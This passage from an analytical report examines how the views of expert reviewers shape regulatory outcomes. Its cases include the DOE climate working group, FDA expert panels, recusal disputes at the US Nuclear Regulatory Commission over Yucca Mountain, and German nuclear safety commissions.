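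Their report, which the department published in July 2025, argued that many climate models predict too much warming. It also concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The same day, the EPA cited it in a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from vehicles.

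More than 85 climate scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages, which accused the group of selecting evidence that suited its argument and misrepresenting published research. Several scientists complained that the report had misused their papers. The reviewers also had strong views, so their overall verdict is another opinion. Their specific complaints are more useful than the general ones because anyone can check a citation against the paper it refers to. In September 2025, a National Academies committee separately concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

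Wright defended his choice of authors, saying he had picked them for their rigor and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. The department presented the report as a contribution to an open debate and invited public comments. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a dissenting report, but it would be stronger if the department had commissioned a second team with the opposite view. The group also worked quickly, finishing its first draft in about two months.

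Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, filed a lawsuit alleging that the working group had operated in secret in violation of FACA. Wright dissolved the working group in September 2025, but the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that Judge William Young ruled on January 30, 2026, that the department had acted unlawfully in forming it. He rejected the administration's argument that FACA didn't apply, holding that the working group had been a federal advisory committee and so had to meet the act's requirements on openness and balance. The ruling concerned how the department had formed the working group, not whether the five authors read the evidence badly.

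The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, but it based the final decision on legal arguments and said it wasn't relying on the group's report. As with the vaccine schedule, the officials could get the policy they wanted without the panel.

### Two FDA panels in one week

In July 2025, the FDA held public discussions with two groups of outside experts, four days apart. Both groups were among the informal panels that GAO found were not subject to FACA's balance requirement, and neither took a formal vote.

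The first panel, on July 17, discussed hormone therapy for menopause. These drugs carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia. Most speakers thought the warning exaggerated the risks and frightened women away from a useful treatment. They argued that it relied too heavily on a large trial whose participants were 63 on average, older than most women who start the therapy. Critics objected that supporters of hormone therapy dominated the panel, and that some of them prescribed it or had ties to companies that sold it. The critics asked the FDA to hold a regular advisory committee meeting before changing the labels.

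The second panel, on July 21, considered the use of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressants, in pregnancy. Several speakers linked these drugs to miscarriage, birth defects or autism. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced" and said that only one of its ten experts had spoken about how important the drugs are in pregnancy. The College mainly objected that the panel had neglected the dangers of untreated depression. In the terms of the worked example, most speakers had discussed the harm of a false approval but not that of a false rejection. Comparisons between women who do and don't take antidepressants are also hard to interpret, because depression itself can affect a pregnancy.

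The FDA announced in November 2025 that it would remove most of the boxed warnings from hormone therapy, without having held the regular committee meeting. The decision may still have been right. Many specialists outside the panel had long wanted the warning removed from low-dose vaginal estrogen, which puts very little of the hormone into the bloodstream. The evidence on pills and patches was more contested, and a panel with more skeptics might have helped the agency consider them separately from vaginal estrogen.

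The FDA convened both panels, but critics thought the first was too keen on a treatment and the second too hostile to one. An official who asked candidates about their general attitude to medicines would have missed this difference, because what mattered was their attitude to the particular drug. The first panel's conclusion also matched the view of the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, who had argued in a 2024 book that doctors had scared women away from hormone therapy without good reason.

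### What changed besides attitude

None of these cases isolates the effect of panel members' attitudes. When Kennedy replaced the ACIP panel, the members' experience, the time spent on recruitment and the role of medical societies all changed, along with any change in opinions. The political leadership had also changed, and it made some of the same decisions without the committee. The CDC might have cut the childhood schedule in January even if the new members had been enthusiastic about vaccines.

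It's also unclear what the new members thought of vaccines. The medical groups inferred their attitudes from public statements and the members' political associations, while a government lawyer told Murphy that the dispute was "not pro- versus anti-vaccine" and that both sides believed in vaccines. Inexperience is also a poor guide to members' attitudes. Joseph Hibbeln, the psychiatrist on Murphy's list of people with no vaccine experience, was among the members who voted against the hepatitis B change in December.

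Researchers have compared drug committee members who voted on the same question. Doing the same for the December vote would at least hold the evidence and the political climate constant, but only eleven people voted, and the same secretary had chosen them all. Researchers could learn more if qualified candidates had their views recorded and some were then appointed at random. Officials trying to change a policy quickly have little reason to run such an experiment.

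There is also little evidence on whether the decisions became worse. Murphy found the medical groups' evidence of a danger to public health more convincing than the evidence against it, and noted that the government had barely contested the point. This was a preliminary judgment in a lawsuit, not a measurement of disease. The government's lawyers said the aim was to increase the use of widely accepted vaccines such as the one for measles. Vaccination rates could in principle show whether the new schedule did this, but the court restored the earlier schedule after about ten weeks, so any later change would be hard to attribute to the new one.

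Even without outcome data, the worked example shows that an official learns little when a panel chosen for a known view expresses that view. A skeptic's rejection raises the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 14%, while a neutral's raises it to 27% and an enthusiast's to 57%. The public therefore has little reason to treat the expected verdict from such a panel as independent support for what the official already thought. A verdict against the panel's known leaning is much more informative. If Kennedy did choose the members for their skepticism, the three votes against the hepatitis B change deserve more attention than their number suggests.

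## US nuclear licensing: who may sit in judgment on a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has more power than an advisory panel. It decides contested cases much as a court does, and any party can argue that a commissioner is too biased to take part. These arguments have left a long written record of when an opinion should disqualify someone.

### Who decides

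A company that wants to build a reactor applies to the NRC, whose staff check the design. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, reviews the application separately and gives advice. If opponents challenge the license, a three-member licensing board hears the evidence. Five commissioners sit above them all. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, explains in *Decision on the Motion of Nye County, Nevada, for Recusal/Disqualification* that the commissioners review a board's rulings much as an appeals court would, using the record the parties have made.

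The president nominates members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three can belong to the same party, but this is a crude way to balance the commission because members of the same party can disagree about reactors. Germany has gone further by appointing both known critics and known supporters of nuclear power to some safety reviews.

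Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission funded reactor research, encouraged utilities to build nuclear plants, and decided whether those plants were safe. By the early 1970s, critics were arguing that its promotional work had weakened its attention to safety. Congress abolished it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The act addressed the old agency's conflict of interest without screening anyone for their opinions of nuclear power. Most of its regulatory staff moved to the NRC and presumably kept those opinions.

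### The legal test

The test for removing a decision maker from a contested case comes from *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970). The Federal Trade Commission had accused Cinderella of falsely advertising that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. An agency judge dismissed the complaint, and the agency's lawyers appealed to the full commission. While the appeal was pending, its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech criticizing newspapers for running ads about "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". He then took part in the ruling against Cinderella. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the case back. It held that an official must not take part if a disinterested observer could conclude that the official had to some extent judged the facts and law of the case before hearing it.

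The test for bias is different when an agency makes general rules. In *Association of National Advertisers v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), advertisers tried to remove a later chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from a proceeding on television advertising to children because he had criticized such advertising in speeches and interviews. A lower court applied the Cinderella test and disqualified him. The D.C. Circuit reversed, reasoning that rules set policy for the future, whereas a contested case usually judges what someone has already done. An official can be removed from rulemaking only on clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

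The same court applied the stricter Cinderella test to the NRC in *Nuc Info & Resrc Svc, et al v. NRC, et al* (2007). The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, opposed a license for a uranium enrichment plant. It asked Commissioner Edward McGaffigan to step aside because he had earlier called it the "Nuclear Disinformation Resource Service" and said that one of its experts knew nothing about radiation. He refused, and the court upheld his refusal because he had made the remarks in an unrelated proceeding and had not prejudged this license. Taking a public position or expressing strong views is not enough to disqualify an official.

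The law removes reviewers who have stopped responding to the evidence, but it allows almost any threshold for approval. The skeptic in the worked example who rejected two thirds of the safe systems could stay, because that skeptic still approves a system when the evidence is reassuring enough.

### Critics and supporters of Yucca Mountain

The longest dispute over commissioners' opinions concerned nuclear waste. Congress had chosen Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the place to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel, and the NRC had to decide whether to license a repository there. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada spent much of his career trying to stop the repository.

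In 2005, Reid got his science adviser, the physicist Gregory Jaczko, onto the commission after blocking about 40 of President George W. Bush's other nominees, according to Physics Today's *NRC Commissioners Appointed* (2005). The administration had resisted because of Jaczko's link to Reid's campaign against Yucca. In the compromise, Jaczko got a two-year term instead of the usual five and agreed not to vote on Yucca for the first year. The same deal gave a two-year term to Peter Lyons, who had advised a senator who strongly supported the repository, but did not restrict his votes on Yucca.

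At a hearing soon afterwards, Senator James Inhofe asked Jaczko to stay out of Yucca matters for his whole term, as an earlier commissioner had done over a conflict of interest. Jaczko replied that he hoped his first year would show he could be fair, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Senator presses Jaczko for longer recusal*. A temporary recusal makes sense for a tie that weakens with time, such as a recent job, but there is little reason to expect a year to change an opinion. Jaczko's recusal also ended more than two years before the Energy Department applied for the license.

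By 2010, Jaczko was the NRC's chairman and the Obama administration wanted to abandon Yucca. The Energy Department asked to withdraw its application, but a licensing board refused, holding that the law did not allow it. That October, Jaczko ended the NRC's review anyway, saying that the agency had no more money for it. The NRC's inspector general found that he had stopped work on parts of the review that were nearly complete and "was not forthcoming" with his colleagues about his plans, according to Government Executive's *IG report criticizes NRC chairman over Yucca Mountain decision process* (2011). Jaczko took the same report as confirmation that he had acted within the law, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC chairman cleared on Yucca Mountain decision*. Even a permanent ban on voting might not have stopped him, because he used the chairman's control over the agency's work rather than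 his vote.

In 2013, the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume the licensing process. The next year, according to the American Institute of Physics, the staff published a 781-page report on the repository's long-term safety and concluded that the design met the NRC's requirements for the period after the repository closes. This suggests Jaczko had stopped a review that was going well for the project, but it doesn't prove the site is safe. A licensing board had accepted nearly 300 objections to the application and suspended the case before resolving them.

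Kristine Svinicki, a nuclear engineer, faced the opposite complaint. She had worked in the Energy Department's nuclear waste office in the 1990s and later handled Yucca Mountain policy for a Republican senator. At her confirmation hearing in July 2007, Senator Barbara Boxer asked whether she had worked directly on Yucca, and Svinicki replied, "I did not, no." Documents later showed that she had been closely involved and had co-written a report on disposing of waste there. Svinicki explained that she had meant she did not work on the license application, and that her work concerned waste inventories and transport.

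Reid opposed giving Svinicki a second term in 2012, but Nevada didn't try to disqualify her. In *Nevada Request That Commissioner Wright Be Recused*, a 2018 filing about a different commissioner, the state said it had never before sought any commissioner's recusal. Reid's spokesman said she had lied to Congress and put the industry's interests ahead of safety, according to HuffPost's *Obama Defies Reid On Key Appointment*. Republicans said Democrats were punishing her for joining a complaint against Jaczko. All four of his colleagues, two from each party, had written to the White House about his conduct, and he resigned in May 2012, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. Some Democrats supported Svinicki. In June the Senate confirmed her and Macfarlane, a critic of Yucca, on the same day and without dissent, as Los Angeles Times' *Yucca Mountain critic among nominees confirmed to nuclear panel*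 (2012) recounts.

Earlier work on a project can be a stronger reason for recusal than an opinion about it. Under an NRC precedent, a scientist who provided technical services to one side of a matter must recuse from that matter. George Apostolakis, another commissioner, withdrew from the Yucca case in 2010 because of his past involvement with Sandia, the Energy Department's lead laboratory for the repository. Whether Svinicki's work should have disqualified her depends on whether research done in the 1990s is part of the same matter as an application filed in 2008.

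Apostolakis's withdrawal left four commissioners to decide whether the Energy Department could abandon its application, and in 2011 they split evenly. Nobody can substitute for a commissioner who steps aside, so removing one for bias can leave the others unable to decide.

The tie is also a small test of whether declared views predict votes. At a confirmation hearing in early 2010, Boxer had asked Apostolakis, William Magwood and William Ostendorff whether they would second-guess the decision to withdraw the application, and all three said no. The Las Vegas Review-Journal noted that this would put a majority of the commission on record against intervening, and that Jaczko might be expected to agree. Two states and two counties asked Magwood and Ostendorff to step aside. The U.S. Department of Energy (2010) argued in response that Boxer had asked whether withdrawing was wise, while the case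 was about whether it was legal. Both men stayed on the case. If they and Jaczko had all sided with the department, it would have won 3 to 1, so at least one of them did not vote as expected.

Two later disputes were similar but involved opposite views of Yucca Mountain. In 2013, Nye County, where the mountain is located, asked Macfarlane to step aside. She had co-edited a book about scientific uncertainties at Yucca and had answered yes when an interviewer asked her in 2009 whether the site was unsuitable. In 2018, Nevada asked David Wright to step aside. He had founded a task force to speed up the repository and had called Nevada's resistance "myopic". He had also told Congress, on behalf of a coalition, that the application showed Yucca would meet the legal requirements.

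Macfarlane and Wright both refused to recuse themselves, citing the rule that strong views don't disqualify. Macfarlane said she had written as an academic to encourage debate and had not looked at the application. In *Decision on the Motion of the State of Nevada for Recusal*, Wright said he had been representing South Carolina's electricity customers, who were paying for the lack of a repository, and had wanted the process to continue rather than to reach a particular result. Wright's testimony seems closer to prejudgment because it was about the application itself, but Macfarlane's answer also came a year after the department had applied.

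Nevada opposed the motion to recuse Macfarlane and filed the one to recuse Wright, so its position matched its interest in the outcome. Each commissioner ruled on their own fairness and refused to step aside, and the courts dismissed challenges to both refusals. In Macfarlane's case, the judges said her refusal was not a final decision they could review, according to Dillon. A party that suspects a commissioner of bias may therefore have to wait until the licensing case is over to get a court to review the refusal.

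The law puts far fewer limits on politicians choosing commissioners for their views. A commentary published by the American Nuclear Society, *The NRC chair and Yucca Mountain*, argued that opposing the repository had become a requirement for anyone who wanted to be chair.

### Jeff Baran's voting record

Jeff Baran, a Democrat, lost his seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over his votes as a commissioner. He had served for more than eight years when his term ended in June 2023, and President Biden had nominated him for another. Portuondo (2024) reported in *NRC nominee's demise stokes fears about nuclear oversight* that the White House gave up on the nomination because of opposition in the Senate. Every Republican would have voted against him, and Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema would not promise their support.

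The main case against him came from pro-nuclear environmental groups. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Case Against Jeff Baran* lists three times he cast the only vote against a proposal to adapt the NRC's rules to advanced reactors. One proposal would have let small reactors replace retiring coal plants, and another would have relaxed emergency planning for designs with a lower accident risk. He also wanted emergency plans to cover accidents expected less than once in 10 million years of operation. His critics argued that such caution made people less safe, because new reactors would replace fossil fuels that pollute the air and warm the climate.

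Baran's supporters said he had enforced tough but reasonable standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called him a tireless defender of the safety rules against an industry campaign to weaken them. The Good Energy Collective, a pro-nuclear group, endorsed him and said he understood the need to license new reactors safely and quickly. Baran told senators in 2017 that his job was to focus on safety and security, "not to weigh in on the pros and cons" of nuclear power, according to Nuclear Newswire, the American Nuclear Society's news service.

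Much of this dispute is about the harm done by wrongly rejecting a reactor. Baran's critics wanted the NRC to count the harm from coal and gas plants that stay open when a reactor isn't built, while Baran thought that was for someone else to judge. Counting that harm would raise the NRC's threshold for rejecting a reactor. Congress moved toward the critics' view in 2024, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

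Baran's votes show that he was more cautious than his colleagues, but not whose level of caution was better. His votes also had less effect than some critics implied. Nuclear Newswire reports that the groups accused him of repeatedly casting the deciding vote against improvements, but he was outvoted in the three cases that the Breakthrough Institute describes.

A voting record is better evidence of how someone decides than a résumé or a speech. But when an appointing body uses it to choose reviewers, commissioners who want another term learn that a lone dissent can end their career. The body could avoid this by giving reviewers a single long term.

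### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. He set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordered a wholesale revision of the rules. He also ordered the agency to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

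Telling reviewers to give more weight to benefits mainly changes their threshold for approval. Cutting back the safeguards committee would make the NRC worse at telling safe reactors from unsafe ones, because a second group of experts may catch faults that the staff missed, unless the committee had been spending its time on routine matters where it found little.

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner and former chair whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump gave no cause. A White House spokesperson said that organizations work better when their leaders are rowing in the same direction, which is close to an argument for selecting by attitude. According to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026), the Court gave the president more power over these agencies a year later, and critics said he could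 use the ruling against the NRC. A president may now be able to remove a commissioner over a disagreement much more easily than a party to a case can get one removed for bias.

The current chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors faster (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). In a September 2026 letter to him, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings and changes to 47 regulations under the order. One proposal would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds instead. The Appropriations Committee supported more efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of so many changes, and asked what part the safeguards committee had played in them.

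Because these are rulemakings, anyone seeking to disqualify a commissioner would have to prove that the commissioner has an unalterably closed mind. A commissioner who had campaigned for looser rules could almost certainly take part.

There are early signs of faster licensing. In December 2025, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, after about 18 months instead of the originally scheduled 27. The order can't be the only cause, because the company had applied before it was issued and Congress had already been pushing the agency to move faster. The first major reactor rule under the order came in October 2026, according to Newsroom America. It lets applicants use test data from reactors that the energy and defense departments have demonstrated. Faster reviews could mean that the NRC has cut wasted effort or that it is checking less,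 and it isn't possible to tell which from review times alone.

### Field, employer and views of nuclear risk

Nuclear experts' views of risk vary with their profession and employer, much as AI experts' views did in Field's survey. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, particularly nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more opposed to imposing risks on people without their consent.

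Regardless of field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organizations, for private laboratories or as business consultants. The survey can't show whether people chose employers who shared their views or adopted those views at work. It also can't show which group judged the risks correctly.

Macfarlane wrote that commissioners had typically gained their expertise in the nuclear navy, in Congress or as professors of nuclear engineering. If the survey's pattern still holds, a commission with more engineers will tend to see less risk than one with more biologists.

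### Judging decisions about rare accidents

No well-known study has linked the attitudes of NRC commissioners to the safety of the plants they regulate. Their votes and written reasons are public, so researchers could estimate each commissioner's threshold for approval, as they have for drug committees, but it would be difficult to find out which commissioners were right.

Suppose that a careful commission keeps the rate of severe accidents at one per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and a lax one lets it rise to three. With 100 reactors, a five-year term covers 500 reactor-years. If accidents happen independently at a rate *r*, the probability of having none in *T* reactor-years is

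P(no accidents) = exp(−*rT*).

The careful commission then has a 95% chance of a term without a severe accident, and the lax one has an 86% chance. An accident-free term is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of commission is in charge. A clean record would have to last about 15,000 reactor-years, or 150 years with 100 reactors, to be 20 times as likely under the careful commission as under the lax one.

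Even an accident would be weak evidence that the commission was lax. At least one accident would happen in 4.9% of the careful commission's terms and 13.9% of the lax one's. Someone who initially thought the commission was equally likely to be careful or lax should, after an accident, be only 74% sure that it was lax.

Real accidents are also hard to attribute to individual decision makers. The most serious accident at a US commercial plant happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Atomic Energy Commission had allowed the owner to build the reactor, and the NRC had allowed the owner to run it. Operators' mistakes and a stuck valve also contributed. An investigator would have to work out which commissioners' votes would have prevented the accident.

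After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission set up by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The main regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same arrangement that Congress had ended in the United States in 1974. Japan then created a separate regulator. The commission's findings support separating safety review from promotion, but they don't show that skeptics would have done better than enthusiasts in the same institution.

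False rejections are no easier to measure. To measure what Baran's critics lost when the NRC was cautious, we would need to know which reactors companies would otherwise have built, whether those reactors would have run safely, and how much coal and gas they would have replaced.

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so researchers could study them instead. The NRC already estimates how close certain equipment failures came to damaging a reactor's core. A researcher could compare the rate of such events at similar plants before and after a change in the commission's membership, but only if the agency kept measuring plant performance the same way. According to the Senate letter, the NRC has recently "rebaselined" its system for overseeing reactors, which will make it harder to compare the years before and after 2025.

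## German nuclear safety reviews staffed with critics and supporters

Germany has twice given known critics of nuclear power an official role in reviewing its safety. In 1979, the state of Lower Saxony paid outside scientists to examine a planned nuclear complex and debate its supporters in public. Twenty years later, a federal minister appointed opponents and supporters of nuclear power to the same standing commission.

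### The Gorleben hearing

In November 1976, three federal ministers asked Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony, for a site to handle spent fuel from West Germany's reactors. They wanted a complex with storage pools, the world's largest plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel (reprocessing), and a salt-dome repository for the waste. Albrecht offered Gorleben, a village near the East German border. Rejecting the complex would have put permits for nuclear power plants at risk, because the government had tied them to progress on waste disposal, as Tiggemann explains in *The Elephant in the Room*.

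Before formal licensing began, Albrecht's government wanted to know whether such a complex could be safe in principle. It got opinions from two federal advisory bodies, the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) and the Commission on Radiological Protection (SSK), and commissioned a review by 20 scientists from several countries. Thompson, who led the scientists' work on hazards, describes the arrangement in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (2003).

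Thompson wrote that the state wanted an independent perspective, but he didn't explain how it chose the 20 reviewers. There are signs that it wanted critics. The US government catalog entry for the group's written questions to the RSK and the SSK, *Gorleben international review*, lists the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, as the research organization. Albrecht also referred to "nuclear critics" at the hearing. The state had already heard from the established commissions, so it may have chosen reviewers with a known view to offset theirs. But nobody seems to have recorded what the 20 thought of nuclear power beforehand.

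The state paid the reviewers and gave them a secretariat. They submitted their report in March 1979 and then debated the proponents' scientists in public. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired the debate, and no lawyers took part. Albrecht attended throughout. The published record, Deutsches Atomforum's *Rede- Gegenrede* (1979), lists sessions on March 28 to 31 and April 2 and 3, but Thompson gives April 2 as the last day.

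The two sides disagreed less about routine releases of radiation than the public argument suggested. Albrecht told the state parliament on May 16 that about 25 in every 10,000 West Germans died of cancer each year. If everyone living nearby received the highest dose the state would allow, this figure would rise to 25.01 by a United Nations method of calculation, or to 25.06 by the critics' highest estimates. The critics' estimate of the added risk was six times as high, but it still came to only six extra deaths a year per million people.

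The fuel and waste stores were a bigger problem. They would hold more than 95% of the complex's radioactive material, and a large release could affect people far away. The pools for incoming fuel needed working equipment and reliable staff to stay cool. The hearing also covered terrorism, and Thompson says the risk of a wartime attack was a major factor in Albrecht's decision.

Albrecht concluded that the complex could be made about as safe as other industrial plants, but only with substantial changes, and he refused to license the design as it stood. He wanted the incoming fuel to stay cool without relying on machinery or people. He also wanted no routine storage of highly radioactive liquid waste and a plan for moving dangerous material underground in a war.

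Albrecht then advised the federal government not to pursue reprocessing at all, mainly for political reasons. Public fear had grown, and prominent politicians in the governing parties opposed the plant. West Germany also had no economic need for reprocessing until it decided whether to build fast breeder reactors, which could make much better use of the recovered fuel. Thompson, who recommended the hearing as a model for the United States, mentions the refusal but not Albrecht's finding that the complex was feasible in principle.

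It's hard to know how much the hearing influenced any of this. The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania began on March 28, the day the hearing opened, and Tiggemann writes that the news hit the hearing "like a bombshell". Protesters also marched from Gorleben to the state capital that month. Both events would have strengthened Albrecht's political reasons. His technical demands seem more likely to have come from the hearing, since they concerned stores rather than reactors. But an official following the news from Pennsylvania might also have wanted cooling that didn't depend on equipment or operators.

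The best evidence that the hearing mattered is that Albrecht himself credited it with establishing that spent fuel could be stored safely for several decades. This gave him an alternative to either approving the plant or leaving the reactors with nowhere to send their fuel. In the worked example at the start, reviewers could only approve or reject a system, so the example leaves out the benefit of a review that finds another option.

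### Three opponents, three supporters

The RSK has advised the federal government on reactor safety since 1958, according to SSK's *History*. In October 1998, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office and planned to phase out nuclear power. That December, Jürgen Trittin, the new Green environment minister, dissolved the RSK and the SSK, saying they were too pro-nuclear.

In *Trittin legt schon mal vor*, an article in a left-wing weekly, Lindner (1999) agreed that only defenders of nuclear power had sat on the commissions. Lindner wrote that the commissions' advice was almost binding and carried weight in court and in licensing cases. Lindner also linked the timing to a quarrel within the government. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had just excluded Trittin from talks with the electricity companies about the phase-out.

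Wilhelm Simson, the head of the energy company Viag, soon accepted that critics should have seats. He proposed that each commission consist of one third opponents, one third supporters and one third independent experts. Trittin gave declared partisans a smaller share when he named 14 members to the RSK in March 1999. He described three as opponents, three as supporters and the other eight as neutral. His critics couldn't say that he had appointed only allies, as Kennedy's critics could in the vaccine dispute.

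The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International listed the three opponents and three supporters, but it put Wolfgang Thomas on both sides. It named the opponents as Richard Donderer, of a physicists' office in Bremen, and Lothar Hahn and Thomas, both of the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute. It named the supporters as Werner Hartel, of the Hamburg utility HEW; Wolfgang Hawickhorst, of a nuclear services company; and Thomas again, this time at GRS, Germany's main research organization for reactor safety. The magazine also said that only Thomas and Hartel remained from the old commission, so Thomas was probably a supporter, and the third opponent's name is missing.

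Balancing critics and supporters also brought financial interests into the reviews. HEW ran nuclear plants, and Lindner reports that its chief executive had just demanded that existing reactors be allowed to run for another 40 years.

The eight neutrals mattered more than the six partisans, and Trittin decided who counted as neutral. Suppose the commission decides by simple majority, the partisans vote as expected and each neutral is equally likely to vote either way. Each side then needs five of the eight neutrals for a majority and has a 36% chance of getting them. If two of the supposed neutrals are really opponents, the chance of an anti-nuclear majority rises to 66% and the chance of a pro-nuclear one falls to 11%. An official could therefore tilt a commission considerably while appointing equal numbers of declared supporters and opponents.

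At least one of the opponents later earned the confidence of other safety experts. By 2005, Hahn was technical-scientific director of GRS, and that December he became chair of a nuclear safety committee at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to GRS (2005). He succeeded an official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His post at GRS is weaker evidence of that confidence, because Trittin had planned to change the leadership there too.

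### The balance rule and its critics

Trittin also gave the RSK a new statute, which required it to represent the full range of views that were defensible given the state of science and technology. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act also calls for balanced points of view, but the German rule adds a minimum standard for those views. Someone has to decide which views meet that standard, and in this case it was the minister who chose the members.

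The Free Democrats, a pro-business opposition party, challenged the changes in parliament. Deutscher Bundestag's *Satzungsänderung bei der Strahlenschutzkommission und bei der Reaktorsicherheitskommission und Neubesetzungen* (1999) contains their questions and the government's answers. The party objected that the statute had dropped the list of specialist fields the RSK had to cover, cut the number of members and made it optional to publish recommendations in the official gazette. It also quoted Erwin Lindauer, a former RSK member, as saying that the SSK was now just an instrument of the phase-out.

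The government replied that smaller commissions would work more efficiently and could call in outside experts. It promised to publish all their results. It also said the rule on the range of views went further than a list of fields.

The government's other answers were less convincing. When the Free Democrats asked whether the new members covered all the old fields, it said only that the commissions had enough expertise. When they asked how it had chosen the members, it cited the statute, which required people who could give expert and objective advice. It didn't explain how Trittin had determined anyone's attitude. The Free Democrats' concern about expertise was reasonable, because a commission with a full range of views on nuclear power may still lack someone who understands a particular kind of steel.

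### A rival commission

Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Hesse, which favored nuclear power, responded in October 1999 by founding their own commission, the International Committee on Nuclear Technology (ILK). About half its members came from abroad, including Finland, France and the United States. The state premiers usually appointed the members, according to Bund Naturschutz in Bayern (2008), an environmental group that wanted the ILK abolished. The group said the ILK had no powers and cost more than a million euros a year.

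The ILK soon contradicted the federal government, which, according to ILK (2000), saw signs that German reactors had become less safe since they were licensed. The ILK found that their safety had steadily improved. It cited upgrades to older plants, estimates of the risk of a meltdown, and two decades of decline in reportable incidents and unplanned shutdowns. It concluded that there was no technical or scientific reason to give up nuclear power.

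The ILK also pointed out that German plants had operated for 590 reactor-years without radiation harming health or the environment. Like a clean record in the United States, this is weak evidence, because even reactors that averaged one severe accident per 1,000 years of operation would have a 55% chance of having none in 590. The trends in incidents and upgrades are more informative.

This disagreement doesn't show what difference the members' attitudes made, because the ILK was responding to the government's reasons for the phase-out, not to an RSK opinion on the same question. To compare the two commissions, someone would have had to give both of them the same documents and ask whether a particular plant was safe.

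The ILK recognized that some of its disagreements with opponents were about values. In a 2004 comparison of ways to generate electricity, it ranked nuclear power best on total costs, including costs to health and the environment, but nuclear power did worse if evaluators gave heavy weight to the worst possible accident and to how long the waste lasts. ILK (2009) acknowledged that such weights largely reflect each evaluator's values.

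An outside review supported at least one of the ILK's favorable findings. Five ILK members, four of them foreign, spent four days interviewing staff at Baden-Württemberg's nuclear regulator and concluded that it supervised plants effectively. Their own review was not independent, because the state helped to run the ILK. But the ILK reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency reached a similar conclusion in 2008.

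The ILK closed in 2009, after issuing more than 30 statements. In its final summary, it recommended running German reactors beyond their legal limits and said there were no safety arguments against this. Its last chair, Erwin Lindauer, was apparently the former RSK member whom the Free Democrats had quoted ten years earlier. The balance rule had not persuaded the three states to rely on the RSK, and the public was left with two commissions appointed by governments with opposing policies.

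### Cracks in two Belgian reactors

The RSK's best-known later opinion disappointed opponents of nuclear power. In 2012, ultrasonic tests found many flaws in the steel pressure vessel of Doel 3, a Belgian reactor, and fewer in that of Tihange 2. Experts attributed the flaws to hydrogen in the steel, according to RSK's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsnachweise für die Reaktordruckbehälter der belgischen Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 / Tihange-2* (2018). A pressure vessel holds the reactor's core, so its failure could be catastrophic.

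In April 2016, the RSK still had open questions about the vessels, according to the environment ministry's report on the case (BMUB, 2016). A week after the commission's provisional findings, the ministry asked Belgium to shut down both reactors as a precaution, but Belgium didn't comply. German and Belgian experts kept exchanging information, and by the time the RSK adopted a new opinion on May 23, 2018, most of its questions had been answered, according to BMUV's *Reactor Safety Commission opinion published*. The commission still wanted more experiments to check the methods for calculating how fields of neighboring cracks behave, and the two countries agreed to cooperate on the research.

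In an open letter, .ausgestrahlt's *Belgische Rissereaktoren bleiben brandgefährlich*, twelve anti-nuclear and environmental groups, including one from the Gorleben area, complained that people with ties to the nuclear industry had shaped the opinion. Framatome supplied fuel to the Belgian plants, and its parent company partly owned them. Two Framatome employees sat on the RSK's committee for pressure vessels, and two members of the full commission had worked for Framatome or its predecessor for many years. The groups demanded a new RSK of unquestionably independent people. Nuclear opponents were again saying that the commission was too close to the industry, almost twenty years after Trittin's reform.

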